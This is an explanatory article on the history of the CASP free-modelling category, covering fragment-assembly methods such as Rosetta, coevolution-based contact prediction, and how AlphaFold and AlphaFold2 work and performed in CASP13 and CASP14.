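# The CASP free-modelling category: predicting protein structures without templates

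## The blind test, its score and the years of fragment assembly, 1994 to 2012

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) is a blind test of computer methods for predicting the three-dimensional structures of proteins. A group led by John Moult of the University of Maryland organised the first round in 1994, and rounds have taken place every two years since. Research groups receive the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose structures are still unpublished, submit predictions, and later learn how accurate they were. The free-modelling (FM) category covers the hardest cases, proteins with no detectable relative of known structure to serve as a template.

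A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of twenty common kinds. Each amino acid in the chain is called a residue, and the order of the residues is the protein's sequence. In the cell, most chains fold into a compact shape. Some stretches coil into helices, others lie side by side as strands of a sheet, and their overall arrangement is the protein's fold, or topology. Reading a sequence is cheap, but determining a structure takes slow and expensive laboratory work. In *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, Pearce and Zhang (2021) counted about 180,000 proteins with a structure in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, compared with about 200 million known sequences.

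The oldest shortcut in predicting a protein's structure is to start from a relative whose structure is already solved, called a template. Proteins with a common ancestor keep much the same fold even after their sequences have drifted far apart, so a modeller can copy the template's backbone and adjust the rest. According to Pearce and Zhang, when a protein shares more than half its residues with its template, the copied backbone can come within about 1 ångström of the true structure (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, somewhat less than the length of a typical chemical bond). Accuracy drops sharply below 30 per cent shared residues. Without a template, the modeller has to build the fold from the sequence, which is also called *ab initio* or *de novo* prediction.

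### How a round works

CASP began because published claims overstated how well the methods worked. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues recall in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that several approaches seemed to be advancing fast in the early 1990s but did poorly in real use. Some of the successes may have been "postdiction", where the predictors already knew the answer.

CASP blinds both the predictors and the assessors. The organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have just solved, or are about to solve, and release only the sequences. In the 2018 round, CASP13, automatic servers had 72 hours to return models and other groups had three weeks (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*). A group may submit up to five models per target and must name its first choice "model 1". Independent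 assessors, who may not compete in the category they judge, then compare the models with the experimental structures without knowing which group made each model.

*Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007) reports that the CASP7 organisers released 104 sequences but cancelled four because information about the structures had leaked. It also notes that human teams receive the servers' models and usually start from them, which matters when comparing groups. By then, participation had grown from 35 groups in the first round to 253.

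Large proteins often consist of several domains, parts that fold more or less on their own, so the organisers split many targets into evaluation units and score each separately. CASP13's 80 assessed targets became 111 units. Units with a template that a sequence search can find go into template-based modelling (TBM), those without one go into free modelling (FM), and borderline cases are labelled FM/TBM. *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13* (Abriata and Dal Peraro) reports 32 FM and 13 FM/TBM units.

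The FM label means only that sequence searches found no template. The archive may still hold a protein with nearly the same fold but a sequence that looks unrelated, so FM units can pose very different problems. Abriata and Dal Peraro list one unit, T0991-D1, whose closest known structure scored 73.5 on a 100-point scale of structural similarity, and another whose closest scored 23.8.

Comparisons between rounds are rough because the category's borders and evaluation units also change. In CASP7 a target counted as free modelling if the assessors found no template for it, or if template-free methods had clearly produced the best models, so the results helped define the category. *Evaluation of template-based modeling in CASP13* notes that the organisers are less inclined to split a protein into separate units when some group has placed its parts correctly relative to each other, so units may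 grow larger and harder as predictors improve.

### The score

CASP's main measure is the Global Distance Test total score, GDT_TS. A program lays the model over the experimental structure and counts how many residues fall close to their true positions, taking one atom per residue, the alpha carbon of the backbone. It does this for four distance limits:

GDT_TS = 100 × (n₁ + n₂ + n₄ + n₈) / 4N

Here N is the number of residues in the target, and n₁, n₂, n₄ and n₈ are the largest numbers of residues that any superposition can bring within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. Suppose a protein has 100 residues, of which 40 lie within 1 ångström, 60 within 2, 80 within 4 and 95 within 8. The counts add up to 275, so the score is 275 / 4 = 68.75.

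The older measure, root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), squares every residue's error, averages the squares and takes the root, so one badly placed stretch can dominate the result. If 90 residues of 100 are 1 ångström from their true places and a ten-residue tail is 30 ångströms off, the RMSD for that superposition is about 9.5 ångströms, which looks like failure, while the GDT_TS is 90. This tolerance is useful for FM targets, where models are often right in one part and wrong in another. However, GDT_TS ignores the side chains, the parts of each residue that stick out from the backbone and often do the protein's chemical work.

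Kryshtafovych and colleagues give rules of thumb for interpreting the score. A random model typically scores between 20 and 30, a model above about 50 has the right fold, and one above about 75 has many atomic details right. Researchers usually put the practical ceiling near 90, since experimental structures also contain errors. Lupas and colleagues speak of experimental accuracy only above 95.

Assessors in the FM category have never relied on GDT_TS alone. In CASP7 they found it good for drawing up a shortlist, but they still had to look at the models to rank them. For T0991-D1, for example, Abriata and Dal Peraro rejected both the model with the highest GDT_TS and the one with the highest QCS, a score that compares the placement of helices and strands. They chose a third model that was best on a measure of distortion.

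### What a ranking measures

Targets differ so much in difficulty that adding up raw scores would be misleading, so CASP ranks groups by z-scores. For each unit, a model's z-score is (x − μ) / σ, where x is the model's GDT_TS, μ is the average over all groups and σ is the standard deviation. The Prediction Center, which manages CASP's data, computes the z-scores, drops models more than two standard deviations below the average, recomputes the z-scores, and then raises any that fall below a floor of −2 or 0 to that floor. A group's total is the sum of its z-scores over all units.

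The floor limits how much one very low score can reduce a good method's average. Krzysztof Fidelis (2018), in *Discussion: Free Modeling (FM) category*, a post on the CASP forum, gives the example of a method that scores 1 on four targets and −4 on the fifth. Its average would be 0, the same as a mediocre method's, but a floor of 0 raises it to 0.8.

A z-score measures how many standard deviations a model's score is from the average across all groups. If groups average 25 on a hard target with a standard deviation of 5, a model that scores 40 has a z-score of 3, though it probably has the wrong fold. On an easy target with an average of 85 and the same standard deviation, a nearly perfect model that scores 90 has a z-score of only 1. Fidelis warns that z-scores can overstate accuracy on targets with few good models, which are common in the FM category. A group could therefore win the category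 repeatedly with models that biologists could not use.

### Building a fold from fragments

For much of this period, the leading FM method was Rosetta, a program from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington. Baker (2006) explains the idea behind it in *Prediction and design of macromolecular structures and interactions*. The sequence of a short stretch of the chain biases that stretch towards a few local shapes, and contacts between distant parts of the chain determine which combination of shapes is most stable. Rosetta takes the local shapes from known structures and searches for the most stable combination.

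1. For each short window of the target sequence, the program collects fragments of nine and of three residues from proteins in the archive. It favours pieces with a similar sequence and with the helices or strands that other software predicts for that window. *Enhancing fragment-based protein structure prediction by customising fragment cardinality* gives typical numbers for a later version: 25 nine-residue and 200 three-residue fragments per position. The donors need not be relatives of the target, which is why the method works without a template.
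2. The search starts from a fully stretched chain. The program picks a position at random and replaces the backbone angles there with those of a fragment from the list, and everything beyond that point swings to a new place. To save time it shrinks each side chain to a single point.
3. It computes the energy of the new shape. If the energy has fallen, it keeps the change. If the energy has risen by ΔE, it keeps the change with probability exp(−ΔE/T), so that the chain can climb out of a poor arrangement. The "temperature" T controls how often that happens. This is the Monte Carlo part of the method. Nine-residue fragments do most of the building and three-residue fragments the fine adjustment.
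4. After many such moves the run ends with one candidate, and the program starts again from the stretched chain, thousands of times over.
5. Finally it groups the candidates by similarity. A large cluster means that many independent runs arrived at about the same fold, and the predictor submits models from the biggest or lowest-energy clusters.

The energy in the third step is largely "knowledge-based", meaning that its developers derived it from statistics on solved proteins. If two kinds of residue sit near each other more often than expected by chance, the function gives that arrangement a lower energy. *A population-based evolutionary search approach to the multiple minima problem* describes the full coarse version as a weighted sum of ten terms, including clashes between atoms, how buried each residue is, the packing of helices and strands, and compactness.

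I-TASSER, from Yang Zhang's group at the University of Michigan, begins with larger pieces. It first runs threading programs, which test how well the target sequence fits each known structure and can find relatives that plain sequence comparison misses. Pearce and Zhang describe how its predecessor, TASSER, cuts continuous fragments from the matched regions of several templates, reassembles them by Monte Carlo simulation, and builds the unmatched regions without a template. I-TASSER adds a second pass, which takes the centre of the largest cluster of assembled models, searches the archive for similar structures, and uses these to guide another round of assembly. The approach worked best when threading found useful matches, and it made I-TASSER the top-ranked automatic server in most rounds from CASP7 in 2006 onwards.

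The same group wrote QUARK for targets where threading found no template. It assembles small fragments as Rosetta does but uses a wider variety of moves at different stages of the search. *Principles and Overview of Sampling Methods for Modeling Macromolecular Structure and Dynamics* reviews its results on 34 free-modelling targets, in TM-score, a measure from 0 to 1 on which about 0.5 marks a shared fold. Three targets longer than 150 residues passed 0.5, which was unusual for the time. For one of them, a barrel of strands 169 residues long, QUARK's own five models reached 0.32 at best. A structure that the group extracted by superposition reached 0.5, and refinement with I-TASSER raised it to 0.62.

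### The record

Lupas and colleagues call the predictions for template-free targets in the first round, CASP1, essentially random. CASP2 went a little better in 1996, and one assessor joked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed".

By Baker's account of his own program, Rosetta was the top method for *ab initio* prediction from CASP3 in 1998 onwards, and in CASP4 it produced models of unprecedented accuracy for 21 proteins without detectable relatives. He also judged its predictions good relative to others but "poor on an absolute scale". In favourable cases, at least one of the five submitted models had roughly the right topology, but the fine detail was mostly wrong.

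The high point came in CASP6, in 2004, with T0281, a small bacterial protein. In *Toward High-Resolution de Novo Structure Prediction for Small Proteins*, Bradley, Misura and Baker (2005) describe folding both the target and many of its evolutionary relatives, whose slightly different sequences led the search to different shapes. The target's own sequence kept producing a sheet with helices on both sides, but some relatives produced the correct shape, a sheet with all the helices on one side. The group mapped those shapes back onto the target and refined them with every atom present. Refinement reduced the error from 2.2 to 1.5 ångströms RMSD by Baker's figures (the 2005 paper gives 1.6), and the group called the result perhaps the most accurate blind *de novo* prediction in CASP's history.

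It was one protein of about 70 residues. The group then tried the approach on 16 other small proteins whose structures were already known, using the energy function to choose the model. Five models were within 1.5 ångströms of the known structure. Eight more had the right topology but the wrong side-chain packing, and three failed. Each prediction took about 150 days of processor time.

After that, scores on the hard targets barely improved. Lupas and colleagues date the standstill from CASP5 in 2002 to CASP12 in 2016, while AlQuraishi (2019), in *AlphaFold at CASP13*, describes ten years of relative stagnation in free modelling that ended with CASP11 and CASP12. Just before CASP13, the best models for the hardest targets scored around 40, which is better than random but too low for a reliable fold. Ordinary entries scored lower. *Blind testing cross-linking/mass spectrometry* reports that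 19 groups averaged 36.4 for their first models and 40.9 for the best of their five on a set of CASP11 free-modelling targets. The gap of more than four points arose because groups did not always know which of their own models was best.

Small changes in these averages mean little, though a flat line over a decade is harder to attribute to chance. Abriata and Dal Peraro, who charted the median score of the best FM models across the rounds, warn that the exact definition of an FM unit may vary from year to year. The samples were also small. In CASP8 only 13 of 164 domains were free-modelling targets, so two or three unusually easy or hard proteins could shift the result.

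### Why it stalled

Part of the difficulty was the number of shapes a chain can take. If each residue had only three possible conformations, a chain of 70 residues would have about 10³³ arrangements, and adding 30 more residues would multiply that by about 200 trillion. Using fragments greatly reduces the number, but it still grows exponentially with length.

The energy function could also have been at fault. To distinguish this from a failure of the search, Bradley and colleagues refined the true structure with the same energy function and compared its energy with that of the models the search had found. If the true structure had the lower energy, the function ranked it above the models and the search had never reached it. This was the case for 10 of the 11 proteins where their method fell short of high accuracy.

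That does not rule out the energy function as part of the problem, because Rosetta used two. The detailed one could identify the correct structure, but only from very close by, since a small shift of the backbone is enough to spoil the packing of the side chains. The coarse function that guided the search up to that point left out the side chains. This smoothed the energy landscape and made searching feasible, but it also created false minima, where wrong folds scored as well as the right one.

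Researchers still disagreed in 2016 about what limited fragment assembly. Kandathil, Handl and Lovell (2016), in *Toward a detailed understanding of search trajectories in fragment assembly approaches*, thought it unclear whether scoring, fragments or search was to blame. They showed how a run could stall unnoticed. In one example, the energy and the RMSD kept changing, which looked like healthy exploration, but most of the accepted moves only flipped a loose tail at the end of the chain. *Reliable Generation of Native-Like Decoys Limits Predictive Ability* later attributed the problem to search, because on difficult proteins none of the energy minima its programs could reach were near the true structure.

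This problem was less severe for small proteins, which have fewer possible shapes, and a laboratory could feasibly refine tens of thousands of candidates for one of them. Marks and colleagues (2011), in *Protein 3D Structure Computed from Evolutionary Sequence Variation*, put the range of success at under 80 residues, and *BCL::Fold* reports that fragment methods typically deteriorate at about 150. Accuracy also depended on the type of structure, because fragment moves are good at local structure such as helices but poor at bringing together strands that lie far apart in the sequence. In the 16-protein test, the prediction for a helical protein of 49 residues was off by 0.8 ångströms, while the prediction for a 59-residue protein built mostly of strands was off by about 11.

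Knowing which residues touch despite being far apart in the sequence would have removed most of that search. Some CASP participants believed these contacts could be predicted from the sequences of related proteins. The organisers kept a category for such predictions in CASP7, but Moult and colleagues saw "little sign of progress" in it.

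## From contact prediction to the first AlphaFold, 2014 to 2018

Sequences of related proteins contain indirect evidence of which residues touch. When two residues pack against each other, a mutation that makes one larger may destabilise the fold, and a later mutation that makes the other smaller can repair the damage. Many such paired changes build up in a protein family over long evolutionary periods. A sequence alignment lines up the related sequences position by position, so two columns that tend to change together may mark a contact, meaning two residues less than 8 ångströms apart.

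### Contacts from correlated mutations

Early methods measured the correlation between each pair of columns separately, which made them prone to the transitivity problem. If residue A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also tend to change together, even when they are far apart. In a simple model with two equally common amino acids at each position, correlations of 0.8 between A and B and between B and C produce a correlation of 0.64 between A and C. A real contact elsewhere in the protein with a weaker correlation could easily rank below that pair.

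Later methods solved it by fitting one statistical model, called a Potts model, to all the columns at once. The model gives every possible sequence a probability:

P(a₁, …, a_L) = (1/Z) exp( Σᵢ hᵢ(aᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) )

Here aᵢ is the amino acid at position i of a protein with L residues, hᵢ reflects how common each amino acid is at that position, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ reflects how strongly positions i and j favour particular combinations. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The fit adjusts all these values together until the model reproduces the frequencies in the alignment. The couplings between A and B and between B and C already account for the correlation between A and C, so their coupling can stay near zero. The pairs with the strongest couplings are the predicted contacts.

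A protein of 100 residues has 4,950 pairs of positions and 400 amino-acid combinations for each pair, so the model must estimate nearly two million couplings. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, accurate predictions need at least several hundred suitable sequences. That requirement delayed the method for years. AlQuraishi traces its foundations to work from 1999, when researchers could test the idea only in simulation because large families of sequences were not yet available.

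CASP scores contact prediction on pairs at least 24 residues apart in the sequence. For a protein of L residues, precision is the share of correct contacts among the L/5 that a group is most confident about. For many years the best precision was stuck at about 20 per cent. *Assessment of contact predictions in CASP12* (Schaarschmidt, Monastyrskyy and colleagues, 2017) reports that it was 27 per cent in CASP11 and 47 per cent in CASP12. For a protein of 150 residues, the rise from 20 to 47 per cent means 14 correct contacts out of 30 instead of 6.

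In CASP11, in 2014, most FM targets had too few known relatives for coevolution to help much, as AlQuraishi noted in his 2018 essay *AlphaFold @ CASP13*. T0806, a large protein, was an exception. David Baker's group added contacts predicted from coevolution to Rosetta and produced an unusually accurate model of it.

The next jump in precision, to 70 per cent in CASP13, came from deep neural networks. A contact map is a square grid with a 1 for each pair of residues that touch and a 0 for every other pair, so a program can treat it as an image. Neighbouring strands, for example, show up as diagonal lines. A network trained on thousands of solved proteins can learn such patterns, discard isolated false contacts and fill gaps in the lines. Jinbo Xu's group had developed a serious version of this approach before CASP12, but too late to affect the three-dimensional models in that round. By CASP13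 several groups had similar precision, and for 10 of 31 FM targets every scored contact in the best predictions was correct.

The networks also handled small alignments, those with few related sequences, better, but nobody had established why. Kandathil, Greener and Jones (2019) could only speculate about the reason in *Recent developments in deep learning applied to protein structure prediction*. *Assessing the accuracy of contact predictions in CASP13* (2019) raises the possibility that the networks partly rely on remembered sequence similarities.

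### How AlphaFold worked

DeepMind, a London artificial-intelligence company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, first entered CASP in 2018, as group A7D. Its system, AlphaFold, predicted whether two residues touched and how far apart they were. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes the template-free version the team had reached by the later part of the round.

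AlphaFold first searches a sequence database for relatives of the target and aligns them. From the alignment, it calculates how often each amino acid occurs at each position and fits a Potts model to get the couplings between each pair of positions. CCMpred, an earlier contact program, reduced each pair's couplings to a single number. AlphaFold's network receives both that number and all 484 raw values.

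The network is convolutional, like those used for image recognition, and has 220 residual blocks in sequence. Each block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, which makes it possible to train so many layers. Many of the filters skip positions so that information from distant parts of the grid can combine within a few layers. DeepMind trained the network on 29,427 protein domains of known structure, cutting the grids into squares of 64 by 64 residues at random offsets so that a single protein could supply thousands of different training examples.

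For every pair of residues, the network outputs a probability for each of 64 distance ranges between 2 and 22 ångströms. A narrow peak means a confident prediction, and Senior and colleagues found that confident predictions did tend to be more accurate. The program then turns the probabilities into a potential, a function that is low when a structure agrees with the predictions:

V(φ, ψ) = −Σ ln [ P(dᵢⱼ | sequence, alignment) / P(dᵢⱼ | length) ] + V_torsion + V_clash

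In this formula, dᵢⱼ is the distance between residues i and j in a trial structure, and the sum runs over all pairs. The probability in the denominator comes from a second, smaller network that receives the length of the protein but almost nothing about its sequence. Dividing by it corrects for distances that would be likely in any protein of that length. If the main network gives a distance a probability of 30 per cent and the reference network gives it 3 per cent, the pair lowers V by ln 10, or about 2.3. V_torsion favours backbone angles that are likely under the main network's predictions, and V_clash, a term from Rosetta, penalises overlapping atoms.

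The variables φ and ψ are the two backbone angles of each residue, which together determine the shape of the backbone. Because V is smooth, the program can calculate how it would change if each angle turned slightly. The program then uses gradient descent, turning all the angles together in the direction that lowers V and repeating the calculation. A run settled after a few hundred steps. In CASP13 the program made 5,000 runs per chain, most of them starting from the best earlier structures with random noise added to the angles, and kept the structure with the lowest V.

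Rosetta used the same energy function for every protein, and its searches often got stuck in false minima. AlphaFold built a new function for each target, which AlQuraishi describes as very smooth, with a minimum close to the average fold of the target's family. Finding a low point was no longer the main difficulty. In *De novo protein folding using statistical potentials from deep learning*, Evans, Jumper and colleagues told the CASP13 meeting that sampling mattered less and less compared with the network's predictions. They also reported that the models showed little diversity even when they were wrong. Agreement between independent runs, which Rosetta's users had taken as a sign of a correct fold, was therefore weaker evidence for AlphaFold.

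Senior and colleagues used 377 protein domains to test how much each part of the potential contributed to accuracy. With the full potential, the average TM-score was about 0.64. Without the distance term, it fell to 0.266, too low to indicate that the predicted and real structures shared a fold. Merging the 64 distance ranges into broader ones reduced accuracy only when fewer than six were left, so the program needed only rough distances. Removing the torsion term, the clash term or the reference network made little difference.

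### Three variants in one entry

Much of what DeepMind submitted came from an older design, fragment assembly. *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks* (Senior, Evans and colleagues) describes three systems, two of which still assembled fragments. A neural network generated their fragments, which earlier methods had taken from solved structures. The table follows the method description that the team gave to CASP, *De novo structure prediction with deep-learning based scoring* (Evans, Jumper and colleagues).

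| Variant | How it built the model | How it scored the model | When the team used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assembly of nine-residue fragments | Predicted distances and a Rosetta energy term | Almost throughout |
| 2 | Assembly of nine-residue fragments | A network trained to predict GDT_TS | Before target T0975 |
| 3 | Gradient descent on the whole chain | Predicted distances, predicted angles and a Rosetta energy term | From T0975 on |

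The team discovered only midway through CASP13 that gradient descent worked. From T0975 on, its first model for each target came from variant 3, and the other four were the best of the remaining structures from variants 1 and 3. AlphaFold's published scores therefore come from a mixture of methods. Senior and colleagues later ran gradient descent on the earlier targets, and on average it did better than fragment assembly in every difficulty category. Gradient descent also removed the need to guess where a long chain divides into domains, which was a common source of error.

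### The CASP13 results

In earlier rounds, the accuracy of the best models fell steeply as targets became harder. In CASP13 it stayed above 60 GDT_TS even for the hardest targets, compared with about 40 two years before. These scores are for the best model from any group, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues found a similar, slightly smaller improvement when they averaged the six best groups on each target. Several groups produced good models for T0969-D1, a domain of 354 residues, and the best model placed most of the core within 2 ångströms. The accuracy of fragment methods had usually declined at less than half that length.

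The organisers found little sign that the targets had become easier. The average difficulty of FM targets had hardly changed over three rounds, and their similarity to the nearest known structures was almost the same in CASP12 and CASP13. Sequence databases were growing fast, but larger alignments could not explain all of the gain, because CASP13 models were on average more accurate than CASP12 models at every alignment depth. Sequences from metagenomics, which reads DNA directly from soil, seawater and other samples, made a clear difference to the alignments of only two FM targets.

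AlphaFold led the FM ranking by a wide margin. Senior and colleagues count 31 FM and 12 FM/TBM domains, one fewer of each than the assessors listed at the meeting. When each group was scored on the best of its five models, AlphaFold's z-scores on the FM domains added up to 52.8, and those of the next group, Yang Zhang's, to 36.6. AlphaFold therefore averaged about 1.7 standard deviations above the field per domain, and Zhang's group about 1.2. Over all 43 domains, the totals were 68.3 and 48.2. AlphaFold reached a TM-score of at least 0.7 on 24 of these domains, and the next best method did so on 14.

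Published averages for AlphaFold's GDT_TS range from just under 60 to 70, and they measure different things:

- The 2019 paper by Senior and colleagues gives 61.4, an average over the FM and FM/TBM domains. It appears beside the z-score total of 68.3, so it probably also uses the best of five models. Only 11 of the 43 domains reached 70.
- Smith (2020), in *AlphaFold advances protein folding research*, puts the best 2018 result at "under 60". She compares it with a median for the hardest targets in 2020, so it is probably a median too.
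- Some later accounts give 70 as AlphaFold's average on very difficult targets, which does not fit the 61.4. AlphaFold did average 70.5 over all 112 domains, including those with templates, and this may be where the number comes from. On that wider set Zhang's group was slightly ahead, with 71.7.

An average of 61.4 is in the range for a correct fold but too low for accurate atomic detail.

### Alignment depth and the misses

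Most of the accuracy of AlphaFold's network came from the alignment. *Deep Learning distance, torsion and score predictions for de novo structure modelling*, by Evans, Jumper and colleagues, reports that 50.7 per cent of a single network's L top-ranked long-range contacts were correct on CASP12's FM domains. Without the alignment features, precision fell to 13.6 per cent.

The three-dimensional models from all groups show the same dependence on alignment depth. Researchers measure this depth as Neff, the number of sequences left after discounting near-duplicates, and often divide it by the protein's length L. Every CASP13 FM target with Neff/L above 1 had a best model above 50 GDT_TS, and so did most targets with Neff/L above 0.1. A 150-residue protein would need only about 15 effectively different sequences to pass the lower threshold.

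AlphaFold had some of its largest leads on proteins with few relatives. T0990 has three domains, each with 36 to 42 aligned sequences. AlphaFold's first models scored 85.2, 45.9 and 48.7, at least 16 points ahead of the best competitor on each. Two of those scores are below 50, the usual threshold for a correct fold, but Abriata and Dal Peraro list the third domain among the very hard targets whose folds predictors captured, and they rate AlphaFold's model of it the best. On T0998, the alignment was too poor for coevolution methods to work well, and Abriata and Dal Peraro judged another group's model, from ZHOU-SPOT, to be by far the best.

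Groups predicted some targets well despite small alignments. T1008-D1 had only 77 residues and, as a designed protein, almost no related sequences. One model of it reached 91 GDT_TS, and many groups did nearly as well. A model of T1001-D1, which had 139 residues and a Neff/L of just 0.04, reached 74.

Abriata and Dal Peraro could not name a best model for two very difficult units. For T0981-D2, with a Neff/L of 0.07, the model with the highest GDT_TS looked reasonable but lacked the last strand, which is far from the others in the sequence. The models that included the strand were too poor overall. For T0989-D2, with a Neff/L of 0.01, some models got the central sheet roughly right, but none correctly placed the long tail at one end or the pair of strands at the other. The assessors were more generous in their later paper, *A further leap of improvement in tertiary structure prediction in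 CASP13* (2019), which reports that every unit had at least one model that roughly captured its overall shape. The two judgements are compatible if "roughly" allows for a misplaced or missing piece.

### The verdict in 2018

Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that, for single proteins, the problem of generating a model with the correct topology was "essentially solved", provided there was an alignment of at least a few dozen sequences, as there was by then for most protein families. They also wrote that models were still far from matching the accuracy of X-ray structures or supporting drug design. Senior and colleagues likewise did not consider their own system's FM models reliable enough for a detailed understanding of hard structures.

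The claim is reasonable for targets with Neff/L above 1, all of which scored above 50. It is less secure near the stated minimum of a few dozen sequences, where AlphaFold's first model for one T0990 domain scored only 45.9. It also relies on the best model submitted by any group, and a biologist with a new protein would not have known which model that was.

AlQuraishi, who had competed in CASP13 with his own method, thought the problem was not solved. In his essay he tried to separate DeepMind's contribution from the field's overall progress by projecting the average gain per round between CASP10 and CASP12 forward to CASP13. The second-best group's gain matched the projection almost exactly, and AlphaFold's was nearly double, which he summed up as "two CASPs in one". He warned readers not to rely heavily on a trend drawn from so few rounds.

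Other groups already had many of the same components. Xu's program RaptorX also predicted distances with a deep network, but it used only the mean and spread of each prediction and passed them to a simple folding program. Zhang's group had a sophisticated folding program, I-TASSER, but gave it only contacts. AlQuraishi thought that the two combined might have rivalled AlphaFold, and that the groups had not done this because they worked in secret between rounds. MULTICOM, from the University of Missouri, came third. In *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2019) credit deep learning and distance prediction for that result.

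AlQuraishi guessed that about half of AlphaFold's improvement came from its ideas, chiefly using the whole distance distribution as a potential, and half from the engineering of its network. DeepMind's own contact scores suggest that the ideas contributed more. On the 31 FM domains, 57.9 per cent of AlphaFold's top L/2 long-range contacts were correct, within 0.1 percentage points of the best competitor. A much better network should also have predicted contacts more accurately. This evidence is not conclusive, because a contact score tests the predictions only at 8 ångströms, and AlphaFold used distances up to 18.

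In the essay, AlQuraishi also predicted that if the trend including AlphaFold continued, the average GDT_TS might reach about 85 in two more rounds, which he was willing to call a solution for the overall fold. He doubted that the trend would continue without new ideas, since DeepMind's arrival was a one-time boost, but DeepMind's next system reached that level in a single round.

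## AlphaFold2's results in 2020

DeepMind entered CASP14 in 2020 under the team name AlphaFold2, with a completely redesigned system. The 2018 version used separate steps for couplings, distances and the folded chain. AlphaFold2 is a single network that takes in the alignment itself and outputs the position of every atom except the hydrogens.

*Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) explains why it helps to have one network do everything except the search for related sequences. When a network predicts distances pair by pair, they can contradict one another, and a separate program has to find a compromise. With a single network, training can start from the errors in the final atom positions and adjust all the earlier steps together.

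### From alignment to atoms

The first part of the network, the Evoformer, works on two tables at once. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each residue of the target. The other has a cell for every pair of residues. Each cell holds a list of numbers, which the network revises many times.

Many of the revisions use attention, an operation that researchers first developed for machine translation. Each item, here a residue, produces a query q, a key k and a value, all of them lists of numbers. The weight that residue i gives to residue j is

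wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√c + bᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√c + bᵢₘ)

where c is the length of the query and key lists, and b is an extra term from elsewhere in the network. The weighted average of all the values then updates residue i. Unlike the convolutions of the 2018 network, attention starts with no preference for neighbours, which suits proteins because residues far apart in the chain often touch.

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe 48 Evoformer blocks in sequence. Each block does three main things:

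1. It applies attention within the alignment table. The pair table supplies the term b, so the network's current estimate of how residues relate to each other influences how it reads the sequences.
2. It updates the pair table from the alignment table. For each pair of columns, it multiplies their entries and adds up the products over all sequences. This resembles the older search for correlated mutations, but the network learns for itself which patterns matter.
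3. It updates each pair using triangles. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 6 from C, then A and C can be at most 11 apart. One update revises the entry for A and C by combining the entries for A–B and B–C, for every possible B. Another uses attention, with the third side of the triangle as b.

The triangle updates make it easier for the network to learn consistent relations, but they do not enforce the geometric rule. Networks with only one of the two updates were still very accurate, but using both worked best.

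The second part, the structure module, treats each residue as a rigid piece of backbone with its own position and orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module moves and turns them over several rounds, using a form of attention that accounts for their positions in space. The chain's links don't constrain these moves, so the module, unlike Rosetta, can correct one part of the fold without disturbing the rest. The network also predicts the side-chain angles. A short physics-based relaxation at the end repairs bad bonds and clashes but doesn't improve the GDT_TS.

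During training, the program aligns each predicted residue in turn with its true counterpart and measures how far all the other atoms are from their true positions, capping very large errors. This measure penalises mirror images of the true structure, even though the distances between atoms are the same in both.

The network then feeds its output back in, which DeepMind calls recycling. Four passes through 48 blocks give 192 steps. Jumper and colleagues trained extra structure modules to show the predicted structure after each step. For T1024, a transport protein, the network found the fold of both domains within the first few blocks. For T1064, a coronavirus protein, it kept rearranging the strands until almost the last step.

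AlphaFold2 also estimates its own accuracy for each residue. This estimate, pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100 and predicts how well the model will reproduce the distances between that residue and its surroundings. On 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data, a chain's average pLDDT had a correlation of 0.76 with its measured accuracy. DeepMind used pLDDT to rank its five CASP14 models. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that over 92 domains, the models ranked first averaged 88.0 GDT_TS and the best of the five for each domain averaged 88.8. Imperfect ranking therefore lowered the average by less than one point, compared with more than four for the groups on free-modelling targets in CASP11.

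DeepMind took training structures from the public archive up to April 2018. It also ran an early version of the network on about 356,000 sequences, without using known structures for them, and kept the confident predictions as additional training data. It then trained a new network from scratch, drawing three-quarters of the examples from these predictions.

### Related sequences and manual work

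AlphaFold2 still relies on related sequences. Jumper and colleagues found that its accuracy fell substantially when the alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences, and improved little beyond about 100.

AlphaFold2 predicted two segments of CASP14's largest target, T1044, much more accurately when DeepMind searched for related sequences using the whole protein instead of the segment alone. T1044 is an RNA polymerase of about 2,180 residues from a virus that infects bacteria, and the organisers released nine segments of it as separate targets. When DeepMind searched for sequences related to one segment, T1033, it found few, and the resulting model scored 44.0. A search with the whole protein found more. DeepMind cut the columns for T1033 out of that larger alignment and predicted the segment again, which raised the score to 89.0. For another segment, T1043, the same change raised the score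 from 16.6 to 76.2.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues had seen accuracy drop for FM targets with shallow alignments in the two previous rounds, but they saw no such drop in CASP14. One possible reason is that DeepMind had improved some of the shallowest alignments by hand.

DeepMind competed in the category for human teams, and one researcher at a time, on a weekly rota, checked the predictions. Almost all of them went in unchanged. The main interventions concerned three targets:

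- For T1044, the team predicted several segments from the larger alignment and used the results as artificial templates for the whole chain. The long chain had otherwise partly collapsed into an unfolded tangle.
- T1024 can open towards either side of the cell membrane, and all five initial models had it in the same state. The team cut the alignment to 30 sequences and supplied templates of the other state. One of the models made this way, submitted third, matched the experiment best.
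- For T1064, the team added sequences and used an experimental version of the network that produced several alternative structures.

These changes raised the average score of the first models by 1.14 points over 92 domains, or about 105 points in total. Nearly all of that gain came from T1064 and the nine segments of T1044, all among the 38 hard units that the topology assessors judged. Spread over those 38 units, the gain is about 2.8 points each, so without manual help AlphaFold2 would have averaged roughly 82 on them instead of 84.6.

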